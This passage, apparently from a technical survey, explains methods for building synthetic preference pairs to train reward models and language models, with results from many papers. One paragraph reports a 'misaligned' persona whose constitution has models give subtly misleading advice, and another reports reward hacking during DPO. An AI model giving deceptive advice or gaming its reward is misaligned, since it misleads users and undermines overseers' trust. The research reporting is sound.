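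A policy can still improve when trained with such a weak reward model. The human-labeled test pairs contain ordinary replies that are often close in quality, while reinforcement learning can move a policy a long way toward replies that score higher on average. Wrong labels also partly cancel out if they don't share a pattern. But the result gives little reason to trust this reward model's ranking of any particular pair of replies.

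The AI-feedback reward models did worse than chance on harmlessness. Yang and colleagues suggest that a small model asked which reply is "less harmful" may react to the word "harmful" and pick the more harmful one. Some of the judging prompts also include helpfulness as a criterion, which can conflict with harmlessness.

### Why a larger judge catches up

In another experiment, Yang and colleagues kept RLCD's pairs of replies but had LLaMA relabel them with the AI-feedback prompts. At 7B, GPT-4 preferred the model trained on the original labels in 76% to 89% of comparisons. At 30B, it preferred that model slightly on harmlessness (55%), but preferred the model trained on the new labels slightly on helpfulness (53%) and clearly on story outlines (64%).

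LLaMA-7B could apparently write a reply, which only requires following a hint, but not judge a pair, which requires reading two replies at once and comparing them.

A simple model, based on the one in Yang and colleagues' appendix, shows the trade-off. Suppose each reply's harmlessness is a number. Replies to the two prompts follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, and the curves' averages are $\mu$ apart. For two replies whose true harmlessness differs by $\delta$, the probability that the construction label is correct is

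$$\sigma(\mu\delta) \approx \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{\mu\delta}{4}$$

when $\delta$ is small. Now suppose a judge perceives each reply's harmlessness with a random error of standard deviation $s$. It picks the better reply with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{2}\,s}\right) \approx \tfrac{1}{2} + \frac{0.28\,\delta}{s},$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. So on close pairs the construction label is more reliable if $\mu$ is greater than about $1.13/s$. A judge with a quarter of the error is only worth ignoring if the gap between the prompts is four times as large.

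Yang and colleagues simulated a gap of 3 and a judge error of 1. On pairs that differed by at most 0.2, the construction label was right 57.4% of the time and the judge 52.8%. But a gap of 3 would make about 98% of all labels correct, far more than the 54% to 74% they measured. The real gap was probably much smaller, and construction labels did better at 7B because the judge was close to useless. Today's judges are far better than LLaMA-30B, so this advantage has probably shrunk. Yang and colleagues suggest using weaker contrasts with larger models, which would produce harder pairs that still have mostly correct labels.

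### Steering activations instead of writing two prompts

In *ICON²*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) object to generating better and worse answers with contrasting system prompts (standing instructions placed before a conversation). A model told to be helpful may add phrases like "I'm happy to help!", and one told to be unhelpful may be curt. These habits stay in the training data even if the system prompts are left out, so a model trained with DPO can learn them instead of quality.

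Chen and colleagues trained two models with DPO on such prompt pairs and on pairs from their own method, Icon². In the table, accuracy is how often DPO's implied reward is higher for the chosen answer than for the rejected one. The win rate is against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length.

| Model | Training pairs | Accuracy at step 50 | Accuracy at step 600 | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
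| Llama 3 8B | None | – | – | 5.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | Contrasting prompts | 87% | 99% | 5.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | Icon² | 56% | 86% | 16.1% |
| Qwen2 7B | None | – | – | 10.0% |
| Qwen2 7B | Contrasting prompts | 83% | 99% | 9.8% |
| Qwen2 7B | Icon² | 54% | 85% | 17.2% |

Chen and colleagues interpret the rapid rise to 99% as reward hacking. High accuracy alone doesn't prove this, because pairs with a large, genuine difference in quality would also be easy to tell apart. The flat win rates show that the pairs taught the models almost nothing useful. This could be because the models learned superficial habits (an isolation failure), or because the rejected answers were so bad that neither model would have written them (a coverage failure).

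The strength of the prompts probably matters too. One negative prompt in *ICON²* specifies a "bad, disrespectful and dishonest assistant" and lists many other faults. This contrast is much cruder than the one RLCD creates with a few words, so the experiment doesn't rule out gentler prompts.

Icon² changes the activations, the numbers that a model computes internally as it processes text. It has two main steps:

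1. Find a direction. The model reads 1,024 instructions, once with a positive system prompt and once with a negative one. For each instruction $i$ and layer $l$, Icon² subtracts the activations at the last token, $v_i^l = h_i^{l,+} - h_i^{l,-}$. Principal component analysis then finds the main direction $u^l$ along which these differences vary.
2. Generate both answers. Icon² now omits the contrasting prompts and adds a multiple of the direction to the activations $z^l$ at every token, $\hat z^l = z^l + \gamma u^l$. The chosen answer uses $\gamma = 0.1$ and the rejected one $\gamma = -0.05$, both in layers 10 to 20.

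The original objection still partly applies, because the direction comes from contrasting system prompts. If those prompts make the model more polite as well as more accurate, the direction may include politeness. The main improvement is control over the size of the contrast. A separate reward model scored the chosen answer above the rejected one in 93.5% of pairs at $\gamma = -0.05$ and in 99.8% at $-0.5$. Chen and colleagues picked the milder setting because a very large gap would make the pairs trivial. The reward model therefore helped ensure that the pairs were ordered correctly, although it didn't label them individually.

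The full method also generates and filters its own instructions, which accounts for some of its success. In a fairer comparison, steering and a conventional method used the same 20,000 instructions. The conventional method samples five answers and uses a reward model to pick the chosen and rejected ones. Steering led to higher win rates in all eight versions of this test, by 0.8 to 2.9 percentage points.

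### Answers with and without a constitution

The positive prompt can contain a constitution, a written description of how the model should behave, instead of a single word. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) uses constitutions of about ten first-person statements each for 11 personas, including a humorous one, a loving one and one devoted to human flourishing. For each prompt, the chosen answer comes from a larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, with the constitution in its system prompt. The rejected answer comes from the model to be trained (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B or Gemma 3 4B), without the constitution. That model is then trained on the pairs with DPO.

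Two things differ between the answers, the constitution and the model. If $T$ is the teacher, $S$ the student and $c$ the constitution, the ideal score from the previous section splits into two parts:

$$\log\frac{T(y \mid c, x)}{S(y \mid x)} = \log\frac{T(y \mid c, x)}{T(y \mid x)} + \log\frac{T(y \mid x)}{S(y \mid x)}.$$

One part of the difference between the chosen and rejected answers is the effect of the constitution. The other is the ordinary difference between GLM and the student, including formatting, length and commonly used phrases. Using GLM's answers without the constitution as the rejected ones would remove this second part. But the student's own answers are better for coverage, because they show what the student does.

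This confound affects one of the paper's more striking results. Maiya and colleagues measured which of about 150 traits each model preferred to express. The average correlation between the three models' rankings rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after training with the loving constitution. They attribute the convergence to character training, but all three students had also imitated the same teacher. GLM also judged which trait each answer expressed, and Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that model-based evaluation may introduce bias and circularity.

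After training each model on the preference pairs, the method fine-tunes it on 12,000 transcripts in which it describes its own character or talks to a copy of itself. In one test, the untrained model answered first and the trained one continued. A classifier scored 0.79 at recognizing the right persona in Llama's continuations after DPO alone, and 0.95 after both stages.

Maiya and colleagues report little loss of general ability except in the persona they call misaligned, but their results contain at least one other exception. Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell from 54.7% to 47.9% with the flourishing constitution and to 47.4% with the loving one, well beyond the standard error of 1.2 points.

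The misaligned persona shows how much the source assumption matters. Its constitution calls for advice that seems helpful but misleads the user, so the chosen answers are often subtly wrong, while the rejected ones are the student's normal answers. Models trained with the same procedure learned this persona too, and Llama's TruthfulQA score fell from 45.9% to 34.1%. Such a construction label only means "closer to the constitution", so the values come entirely from whoever writes the constitution and from how the teacher interprets it.

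Two 2026 papers keep the model fixed and vary only the constitution, though they don't use preference pairs. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), the teacher and student share the same base weights, but only the teacher has the constitution in its system prompt. The student is trained to reproduce the teacher's behavior without the constitution, using a small trainable add-on to the weights that is active only for the student. This avoids the differences that come from using two models, but the constitution can still have side effects. *Constitutional On-Policy Safe Distillation* (2026) reports that giving a teacher a safety constitution made its answers too short and conservative, and that training the student on them made the problem worse. The fix is to train the teacher first, partly on the base model's original answers with the constitution added to the prompt, so that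 the teacher keeps its normal style.

### A good answer to a different question

Asking for a bad answer tends to produce one that is obviously bad. Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Taught Evaluators*, avoid this by asking for a good answer to the wrong question. Suppose a user asks how to sort a list in Python without changing the original. A model might change the question to how to sort a list in place, then write a fluent, correct answer to that question, which isn't what the user asked for. The preferred answer and the worse one both come from asking a model for a good answer, so tone does little to distinguish them.

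Wang and colleagues use these pairs to train a judge, starting from Llama 3 70B:

1. Select about 20,000 reasoning questions that people had asked a chatbot.
2. Have another model, Mixtral, answer each question, write a related but different question, and answer that too. The second answer becomes the rejected one.
3. Show the pair to the judge in random order and sample up to 15 written judgments.
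4. Keep one judgment that agrees with the construction label. If none does, discard the pair.
5. Fine-tune the original Llama on these judgments, then repeat steps 3 to 5 with the improved judge.

Step 4 combines construction labels with AI feedback. It should remove some pairs whose label is wrong, such as those where the second answer happens to suit the original question. It also removes pairs that are too hard for the current judge, although later rounds can recover these as the judge improves.

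Accuracy on RewardBench, a collection of pairs with known preferences, rose from 75.4% to 88.3% after five rounds of training. The same training on human preference labels from the HelpSteer2 dataset reached 87.0% after four rounds. Asking Mixtral directly for a bad answer also raised accuracy, but only to 80.7% after one round, compared with 83.8% for using answers to a different question.

Does this judge learn about quality or only about relevance? The pairs directly teach it to check whether an answer fits the question. They contain little information about which of two relevant answers has the better reasoning. The results by category suggest that relevance was a large part of what it learned:

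| Training | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.6% | 58.9% | 69.2% | 78.5% |
| Different question, round 1 | 98.3% | 69.0% | 85.7% | 82.6% |
| Different question, round 5 | 96.6% | 84.2% | 91.5% | 81.0% |
| Human labels, round 1 | 96.9% | 70.0% | 88.8% | 86.7% |
| Human labels, round 4 | 94.1% | 77.2% | 91.6% | 85.1% |

All the training questions were about reasoning, but the reasoning score improved only slightly and fell a little after the first round. The biggest gain was in Chat Hard, much of which comes from LLMBar. Many of the wrong answers in LLMBar respond to a similar but different instruction, so the judge had practiced almost exactly the task of spotting them. The safety gain is harder to explain by the training data's similarity to the test. Training on pairs about math or coding also improved safety, so some of the gain probably comes from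 practice at writing careful judgments.

The judge's agreement with people on MT-Bench, a set of conversations with human ratings, rose only from 77.8% to 78.9%. Its accuracy on HelpSteer2's human ratings rose from 65.5% to 71.0%. So the judge got somewhat better at matching human preferences, but by much less than the RewardBench score suggests.

### Hiding part of the image

A vision-language model, which answers questions about images, can hallucinate things that aren't there, partly because it relies on what usually appears together in text. Ordinary preference pairs may do little to correct this. In *mDPO*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained a small model called Bunny on 10,000 such pairs, then repeated the training with every image removed. The two versions scored about the same on a hallucination test, so the model could evidently learn which answers people prefer without using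 the images.

*Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning* (Zhou, Cui and colleagues, 2024) uses a degraded image to make the model guess. Its method, POVID, adds noise to an image until the model has trouble reading it but a person still recognizes it easily. In one example, a picture shows a knife and a plate, and the model has to complete a sentence that already mentions the knife. With moderate noise, it ranks "fork" above "plate", probably because knives and forks often appear together in its training text. With heavy noise, it outputs "pixel", which describes the noise and would make a poor training example.

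To build the rejected answer, POVID gives the model the noisy image and the correct answer up to each position, then takes the model's most likely next token. The rejected answer therefore differs from the chosen one only where the model predicts a different token. POVID generates these predictions during training, so they reflect the model's current mistakes, which helps coverage. Isolation is weaker because the loss evaluates the rejected answer with the noisy image and the chosen answer with the clean one.

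POVID gets worse answers by adding noise to images and by having GPT-4V write false details into correct answers. Before training, 66.8% of the model's image descriptions mentioned an object that wasn't there. Training with the noisy images alone reduced this to 50.4%, training with the false details alone reduced it to 39.6%, and using both reduced it to 31.8%. Zhou and colleagues write that image noise improved every benchmark, but with noise alone, accuracy on yes-or-no questions about objects fell slightly, from 85.9% to 85.2%.

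The mDPO method keeps the answer the same and changes only the image. If $m_c$ is the original image, $m_r$ a degraded one and $q$ the question, the extra loss is

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\Big[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid m_c, q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid m_c, q)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid m_r, q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid m_r, q)}\Big]\Big).$$

One loss term trains the model to raise the correct answer's probability more with the right image than with the degraded one. Since the question and answer are the same in both cases, the model has to use the image to lower this loss and can't do it by learning which phrases people like. The training also includes the usual DPO loss and a term that keeps the chosen answer from becoming less likely.

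Wang and colleagues compared several ways of making the rejected image for Bunny. The table gives the share of answers that mention a nonexistent object.

| Rejected image | Answers with a hallucinated object |
|---|---|
| No image pairs and no extra term (ordinary DPO) | 44.3% |
| A random different image | 40.7% |
| A crop of 20% to 50% | 33.7% |
| Standard image alterations (MoCo v2) | 32.3% |
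| A crop of less than 20% | 27.0% |

A random image is too easy to recognize as wrong. The standard alterations are meant to keep an image's content intact, so they may not make it clearly worse. The small crop is in between, since it shares some features with the original but lacks most of the information needed for the answer. So image pairs, too, benefit from a rejected image that resembles the original, as long as it is still worse.

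The biggest improvement was on questions with a false premise about the image, where Bunny's score rose from 1.50 out of 6 with ordinary DPO to 4.17, as expected if the model had come to rely less on the text and more on the image. But on another test Bunny also mentioned fewer of the objects in the image (67.4%, down from 74.1% with DPO), so it avoided some hallucinations by saying less. A larger model, LLaVA, hallucinated less than its original version and mentioned slightly more of the real objects (52.4%, up from 51.8%).

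Image corruption mainly addresses errors from ignoring the picture. It does less for a model that uses the picture but still misreads a color or draws the wrong conclusion. Bunny's score on questions about objects' attributes fell from 3.92 before training to 3.08 with mDPO. The pairs also make a detailed answer less likely when an image is unreadable, but they don't show the model what to do instead, because no chosen answer includes a statement that the picture is too unclear to tell.

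The same idea could work for text. Wang and colleagues suggest it for other tasks with several inputs. The hospital from the earlier example could remove the page with the warfarin dose from a patient's record, and any dose in the resulting summary would then be a guess. For the training to be safe, some pairs would also need a chosen summary stating that the dose is missing.

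## Editing or truncating a good response

Editing a finished answer gives more control over what changes than writing a new prompt does, but each kind of edit still changes something besides quality.

| Edit | Effect on quality | What else it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Swap a fact | One statement becomes false | The new fact may be unusual, or clash with a later sentence |
| Insert a wrong reasoning step | The solution no longer works | Later steps may continue from the correct number |
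| Insert a software bug | The program fails on some inputs | Comments may still describe the correct code |
| Break the format | The answer is harder to use | Length, and the words at the start or end |
| Switch the language | The user may not understand it | Every word, the length and often the fluency |
| Cut the ending | Needed content may be missing | Length, and often an unfinished last sentence |

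An edit can contradict the text that follows it, which is easy to overlook. Suppose a solution computes 12 × 7 = 84 and then 84 + 16 = 100. If an edit changes the first line to 12 × 7 = 74 but not the second, a reward model can detect the error by comparing the two lines, without checking the multiplication. A language model that makes this mistake itself will probably continue with 74 + 16 = 90, so the lines will agree. To avoid training the reward model to detect only contradictions, a developer can rewrite everything after the edit or train on the edited step alone.

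### Changing the facts in a clinical summary

SYNFAC-EDIT, the method of Mishra and colleagues, starts from reference summaries of hospital records:

1. GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 reads the patient's record and the reference summary.
2. It lists its edits. Each one either adds a detail that diagnosis and treatment don't require or omits one that they do. The prompt asks for equal numbers of both.
3. It applies the edits and writes a new summary, which should sound plausible and have at most five more words than the original.
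4. The original becomes the chosen summary and the edited copy the rejected one.

The word limit and the balance of additions and omissions should keep length from revealing the label, although the prompt still allows the copy to be shorter. The additions are also supposed to come from the patient's record, so an added detail can be true but unnecessary. Training on these pairs may therefore teach a model about relevance as much as about truth.

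In the small medical check mentioned earlier, 72% of GPT-4's omissions but only 35% of its additions introduced a real hallucination. The three reviewers agreed little more than chance on which of GPT-4's instructions had introduced one. They agreed much more on the summaries as a whole, and preferred the edited copy only 6.67% of the time. So the ordering assumption seems to hold for most of these pairs despite the failed edits.

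Mishra and colleagues then trained two small models with DPO and compared them with the same models trained with ordinary SFT. In the table, ROUGE-L measures overlap with the wording of the reference summary, and GPT-4 gave the factuality scores. The last column shows how often two medical students who reviewed 50 summaries found the DPO model's summary more accurate than the SFT model's.

| Model | Training | ROUGE-L | Factuality score | Preferred to SFT |
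|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | SFT | 34.5 | 3.96 | – |
| GPT-2 | DPO, GPT-3.5 edits | 34.7 | 4.24 | 62% |
| GPT-2 | DPO, GPT-4 edits | 37.4 | 4.42 | 78% |
| Llama 2 7B | SFT | 38.0 | 6.48 | – |
| Llama 2 7B | DPO, GPT-3.5 edits | 38.2 | 6.61 | 60% |
| Llama 2 7B | DPO, GPT-4 edits | 40.5 | 6.71 | 60% |

The result for GPT-2 with GPT-4's edits is fairly convincing. For Llama 2, 60% on so few summaries could easily be chance. GPT-4's edits may have worked better because they were smaller, which left fewer accidental differences to learn. Its copies shared far more words with the originals than GPT-3.5's did (a ROUGE-1 score of 0.86 against 0.55). But more of GPT-4's edits also introduced real errors, which could explain the better result too, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

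Mishra and colleagues also tried the reverse, asking GPT to correct a small model's summaries and labeling the corrected version as better. The reviewers preferred the corrected version only 27% of the time with GPT-4 and 33% with GPT-3.5, so they disagreed with most of these labels. It was apparently much easier for GPT to damage a good summary than to repair a poor one. Llama 2 did clearly worse when trained on these pairs than with SFT, although GPT-2 still improved on the factuality measures.

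### Putting an error into one reasoning step

In mathematics, an edit of a few characters is often enough to make a solution wrong. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Subtle Errors in Reasoning*, use such edits in a method called RISE (error-injected self-editing). The model in training creates its own pairs:

1. The model writes five solutions to a problem. A correct solution and an incorrect one, judged by their final answers, form an ordinary pair.
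2. The model edits each step of the correct solution. It replaces, swaps or deletes about ten tokens to introduce a particular error, such as a miscalculation, a wrong substitution or a missing term.
3. A filter discards edits that change too much of the step.
4. DPO trains the model on the ordinary pair and on one or more randomly chosen edited steps.

Each edited pair contains only the correct and incorrect versions of one step, following the same correct earlier steps, so no later text can contradict the error. The two versions are so similar that DPO can make both less likely, so Xu and colleagues add a loss term to keep the correct one likely.

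RISE doesn't check that the edited step is wrong. Xu and colleagues argue that changing almost any number or symbol in a solution breaks it. That assumption is much safer for mathematics than for prose, though swapping the two numbers in 3 + 4, for example, doesn't change the sum. The assumption that the original steps are correct can also fail, because a solution can reach the right answer despite a wrong step, and RISE edits every step without checking it first.

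Training on RISE pairs raised Qwen2-7B's accuracy from 85.4% to 88.4% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and from 52.2% to 59.9% on MATH, a set of competition problems. Llama 3.1 8B improved from 84.0% to 87.9% on GSM8K and from 48.3% to 51.0% on MATH. Most of Qwen's improvement didn't depend on the edited pairs, since its MATH accuracy was only 1.8 points lower without them. However, training on the edited pairs alone worked about as well as training on the ordinary pairs alone, so the edits could partly replace natural mistakes.

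RISE reduced wrong substitutions and missing terms in MATH solutions, which ordinary DPO didn't. To measure this, Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the first error in each failed solution, and it was right in 46 of the 50 cases they checked. Other errors, mainly misunderstandings of the problem or a concept, became more common after both kinds of training, though the increase was smaller with RISE. The training also didn't help the 70B and 72B models solve more problems from AIME, a hard competition where Xu and colleagues think small slips weren't the cause of failure. This is the pattern to expect from the coverage assumption, because no edit in the training data resembles a misunderstood problem.

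Qwen did best with one edited step per problem and got worse with more, while Llama, which writes longer solutions, did best with three. Qwen scored slightly higher on MATH with a random mix of error types (59.9%) than when one type dominated (58.6% to 59.0%).

### Bugs that people inserted to train CriticGPT

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that points out problems in code. The researchers trained it largely on programs with deliberately inserted bugs. The buggy programs weren't rejected answers, so the labels weren't construction labels. But the project is a useful test of coverage because they also evaluated CriticGPT on bugs that nobody had inserted.

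McAleese and colleagues had contractors add subtle bugs to ChatGPT's code and describe each bug as if they had found it in a code review. The contractors also checked that an AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, although the researchers didn't strictly enforce this. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the edited code. Knowing where the bug was made it easier for them to tell a good critique from a bad one, and they agreed with each other more often than they did on unedited code. The researchers trained a reward model on these rankings and used its scores to train CriticGPT with PPO.

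McAleese and colleagues checked for obvious artifacts by training classifiers to tell edited code from unedited code. The task was difficult for small models and larger ones did better, so the edits were at least not trivial to detect.

The natural test bugs came from ChatGPT answers that a person had already rated poorly because of a clear problem. They were less severe than the inserted bugs and easier for people to find. Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to ChatGPT's 62.7% of the time on these bugs. CriticGPT had the help of a search over 28 samples in this comparison, but ChatGPT had more training. Even without the search, CriticGPT found more of the natural bugs and raised fewer false alarms than a version of ChatGPT trained for a similar time. McAleese and colleagues also trained critics only on rankings for unedited code. These critics did much worse on both inserted and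 natural bugs in automated tests, so training on inserted bugs did transfer to natural ones.

The transfer was incomplete, though. Without the search, CriticGPT's advantage over ChatGPT was smaller on natural bugs than on inserted ones, and its critiques of natural bugs could be less complete than ChatGPT's. McAleese and colleagues report that CriticGPT learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. They add that its more cautious style and shorter training may also have made its critiques less complete. A person had found every natural bug in the test, so the test doesn't show how CriticGPT does on natural bugs that people overlook.

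CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT training answers that a person had rated flawless, most of which weren't code. In 24% of the cases where it reported a problem, a second person agreed that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Without critiques, second reviewers gave similarly low ratings to 6% of the answers rated flawless. The figures aren't quite comparable, since the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, but they suggest some transfer beyond code.

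### Other evidence on natural errors

Older bug detectors had transferred much worse. *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors* (He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev, 2022) reports that detectors trained on inserted bugs often had over 90% accuracy on similar test bugs, but that fewer than 10% of their warnings about real software were correct. The rarity of real bugs could explain much of this gap. If 1% of code fragments contain a bug, and a detector correctly classifies 90% of both good and buggy fragments, only about 8% of its warnings will be correct. In the same paper, training first on inserted bugs and then on real ones gave much better results.

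Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) provide stronger evidence in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* that covering the right errors isn't enough. They used supervised training to teach three small models to notice and correct mistakes in four-digit multiplication and small Sudoku puzzles. A fifth of the training solutions contained one to four injected errors, each followed by a statement that it was a mistake and then the correct step. To test the models, they cut off a solution just after its first error and let the model continue. The error was either injected or a natural one made by a copy of the model trained only on correct solutions.

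On Sudoku, Qwen2.5 recognized 94% of the injected errors but only 8% of the natural ones. On multiplication, Gemma 3 recognized 83% of the injected errors but only 20% of the natural ones. Qwen2.5 recognized 78% of natural multiplication errors but corrected only 40% of them, compared with 99% of injected ones. When it failed to correct an error, it sometimes repeated the original mistake.

These failures happened even though the injected multiplication errors closely matched the natural ones. For each of 100 natural errors, Wu and colleagues ran the injector 10,000 times on the same step. It reproduced 95% to 99% of the errors exactly at least once, depending on the model. They attribute the failures to context. The injector puts errors at random places, while a model makes an error where it gives the wrong number a high probability, and it is probably least likely to notice the error there.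 The coverage assumption therefore has to include the context of errors as well as their types. This experiment didn't involve preference pairs, but a reward model built from a similar language model could have the same blind spots.

One alternative is to let errors arise by accident. In *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) asked a coding agent to insert bugs in some runs and to add a new feature in others. If the new feature broke an existing test, they kept the result as a bug. They then took a 32B model already trained on repairs from older datasets and fine-tuned it on successful repairs of these bugs.

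| Additional training bugs | Real software issues solved |
|---|---|
| None | 49.87% |
| Inserted on purpose | 49.87% |
| Caused by adding features | 51.93% |

The accidental bugs were also larger and harder than the intentional ones, affecting 4.2 files on average instead of 1.3, so the improvement may not be due to the bugs being accidental. The improvement is small, and in a 14B model, the same fine-tuning on accidental bugs lowered the success rate from 41.13% to 40.40%.

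*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) combines deliberately inserted bugs with an agent's own mistakes. One agent inserts bugs, another tries to repair them, and the failed repairs become new training bugs. Including these mistakes should improve coverage.

### Choosing the label before writing the response

Facts and calculations are easy to edit precisely, but general qualities such as coherence or helpfulness may require rewriting the whole response. Shen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RMBoost*, do this by choosing the label first:

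1. A language model writes one response.
2. The method decides whether the second response should be better or worse.
3. The model reads the first response and a list of quality aspects, such as accuracy, coherence and coverage. It picks a few of them and writes a second response that is better or worse in those respects.
4. Optionally, an AI judge removes pairs that seem to have the wrong label.

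In one example, the first response summarizes a post about a car breakdown. It mentions that the owners had already called a roadside assistance service when a police officer made them use a different tow truck. The worse version leaves out that call, which is the main reason for the complaint. It is fluent and plausible, but also a sentence shorter.

Naming the aspects gives more control than asking for a bad response. Crome, Srivastava and colleagues' method, also edits named attributes. Shen and colleagues tested whether naming aspects matters by adding RMBoost pairs to existing preference data and training a small reward model, Gemini Nano-1. On a question-answering dataset, the added pairs raised accuracy from 63.67% to 67.97%. When the pairs were generated with only general instructions to write good or bad responses, accuracy stayed at 63.67%. Without the AI judge, accuracy fell by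 less than 1.2 points on all three datasets.

Across four reward models and three datasets, adding RMBoost pairs gave higher accuracy than adding RLCD pairs in 11 of 12 cases and the same accuracy in the other. Many of the differences were under one point. Training on RMBoost pairs alone was worse than training on the existing data in all 12 cases, so the pairs were useful only as a supplement.

Shen and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for their method. They calculate how heavily training counts a manufactured pair relative to ideal data with correct labels. For responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ to a prompt $x$ and a label $l$, this weight is

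$$\frac{P(l)\,P(y_2 \mid x, y_1, l)}{P^*(l \mid x, y_1, y_2)\,P(y_2 \mid x)},$$

where $P^*$ is the probability that the label is right for that pair. A weight near 1 is best. They cancel $P(l)$ and $P^*$, which leaves only the question of how unusual the second response is. But $P^*$ differs between pairs. If the model was supposed to write a worse response and wrote an equally good or better one, $P^*$ is much lower, possibly close to zero, and the pair counts far too heavily. Shen and colleagues make this point about wrong labels from AI judges. Their argument for RMBoost takes the ordering assumption for granted.

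The preferred responses in RMBoost's question-answering pairs also tended to be longer, as in the real preference data. RMBoost matched that pattern more closely than RLCD did. Matching real data may raise accuracy on a test set, but it doesn't show that people want longer answers for their own sake.

### When a shorter answer is worse

Truncation makes the problem with length especially clear. Suppose a user asks, "When did Apollo 11 land on the Moon, and who walked on it?" A good answer is, "Apollo 11 landed on July 20, 1969. Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin walked on the surface." A program deletes the second sentence and labels the shorter copy as worse. The label is right because the copy answers only half the question.

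If the user had asked only when Apollo 11 landed, deleting the second sentence of the same response would leave a complete answer. Users would differ on which version they preferred, but the program would still label the longer one as better. A reward model can learn little from this pair except that more text is better.

Even a few pairs in which the truncated answer is still complete can matter a lot. If 70 of 100 truncated answers lack something the user needs and the other 30 are still complete, a reward model that checks only for needed information will get the first 70 pairs right and guess on the other 30, for about 85 correct. A model that measures only length will get all 100 right. Training therefore favors the model that measures length, even though length is the wrong criterion.

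The developer could discard the 30 pairs, but identifying them would require some of the judging that construction labels were meant to avoid. The developer could instead add 30 pairs in which a complete answer is labeled better than a padded copy of itself. Length alone would then predict the right label in only half of these 60 pairs, and the 70 useful pairs would still teach the model to look for missing information.

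Cutting a response mid-sentence makes the ordering more reliable, since hardly anyone wants an answer that ends with "Neil Armstrong and". But the reward model can then rely on whether there is a final period instead of whether content is missing. A policy that finishes its sentences but leaves out an important fact would then not be penalized.

### Translation pairs of four kinds

Truncation is a more reliable sign of poor quality in translation, where nearly everything in the source belongs in the output. In *Improving LLMs for Machine Translation Using Synthetic Preference Data*, Vajda, Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja (2025) had two 9B models, GaMS and EuroLLM, translate English Wikipedia and news articles into Slovene. They built about 35,000 preference pairs from the translations and trained GaMS on them with DPO.

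| Problem in the rejected translation | Share of pairs | Source of the label |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong language | 22% | A language classifier |
| Truncation | 3% | Less than half as many characters as the source |
| Formatting | 20% | An unwanted phrase added before the chosen translation |
| Lower quality score | 55% | A gap of more than 0.05 in COMET, an automatic quality score |

Only the formatting pairs are edits. In the others, both translations are natural outputs, and an automatic check or score decides which is better.

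After training, GaMS used the wrong language in 0.6% of test articles, down from 9.5%, and truncated 0.2%, down from 3.5%. Its average COMET score rose from 0.722 to 0.757 on Wikipedia and from 0.680 to 0.715 on news. The dataset as a whole clearly helped, but Vajda and colleagues never trained with one kind of pair left out, so the results don't show which pairs caused which improvement.

The 3% of pairs about truncation may have been enough to nearly eliminate it. But the chosen translations in the other pairs had also passed the checks for language and length, so those pairs may have helped too. The same applies to the wrong-language pairs.

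The formatting pairs best satisfy the isolation assumption, because the two translations are identical after the added phrase. But the pairs cover only opening phrases, so a model could learn to avoid those and still add a comment at the end. There is also no direct evidence that the pairs worked, because Vajda and colleagues don't report how often GaMS added such opening phrases before or after training.

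The COMET gains show that GaMS learned to produce translations COMET scores highly. They are weaker evidence of better translation, because COMET also chose the labels for more than half the pairs. GaMS improved much less on SloBench, a public test that compares translations of single sentences with reference translations. Its overall BLEU score, which measures overlap with the references, rose from 0.321 to 0.325. Vajda and colleagues point out that language errors and truncation were rarer in short texts, so there was less for the training to fix.

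GaMS made far more language and truncation errors than EuroLLM, which made them in only 1.4% of test articles. Most of the rejected translations with these errors therefore probably came from GaMS, and the chosen ones from EuroLLM. Those pairs also contain every other difference between the two models' Slovene, including differences in vocabulary and style.

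## Using a weaker model's answer as the worse one

In most of the Slovene translation pairs, an automatic check or score decided which translation was better. A developer can instead have a stronger model and a weaker one answer every prompt, and label the stronger model's answer as chosen without checking either answer. The rejected answers then contain real mistakes, but the developer has less control over what else differs between the two answers.

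### Larger models, reference answers and later checkpoints

*Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback* (Kim, Bae and colleagues, 2023) describes a method called ALMoST. It collects five answers to each question from LLaMA models with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters, prompted with different numbers of example conversations. It ranks the answers by assuming that larger models, more examples and better examples each produce better answers. A reward model trained on the resulting pairs helps select SFT data and then provides the reward for PPO.

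GPT-4 judged several of these setups against another model, Alpaca, in 160 comparisons each. The 30B model won 39 times with five standard examples in its prompt, and the 13B model won 17 times with three. The 7B model won 12 times with either three examples or one, although ALMoST labels the three-example answer as better. Prompt quality mattered more than size, as the 7B model won 52 times with three better-written examples.

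Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the ranking is often wrong for individual answers, so they filter the pairs. One filter removes answers with phrases such as "I don't know", and pairs whose chosen answer is short and also shorter than the rejected one. Another keeps a pair only if a reward model trained on data from a question-and-answer website scores the chosen answer higher, so the final labels depend partly on a judge.

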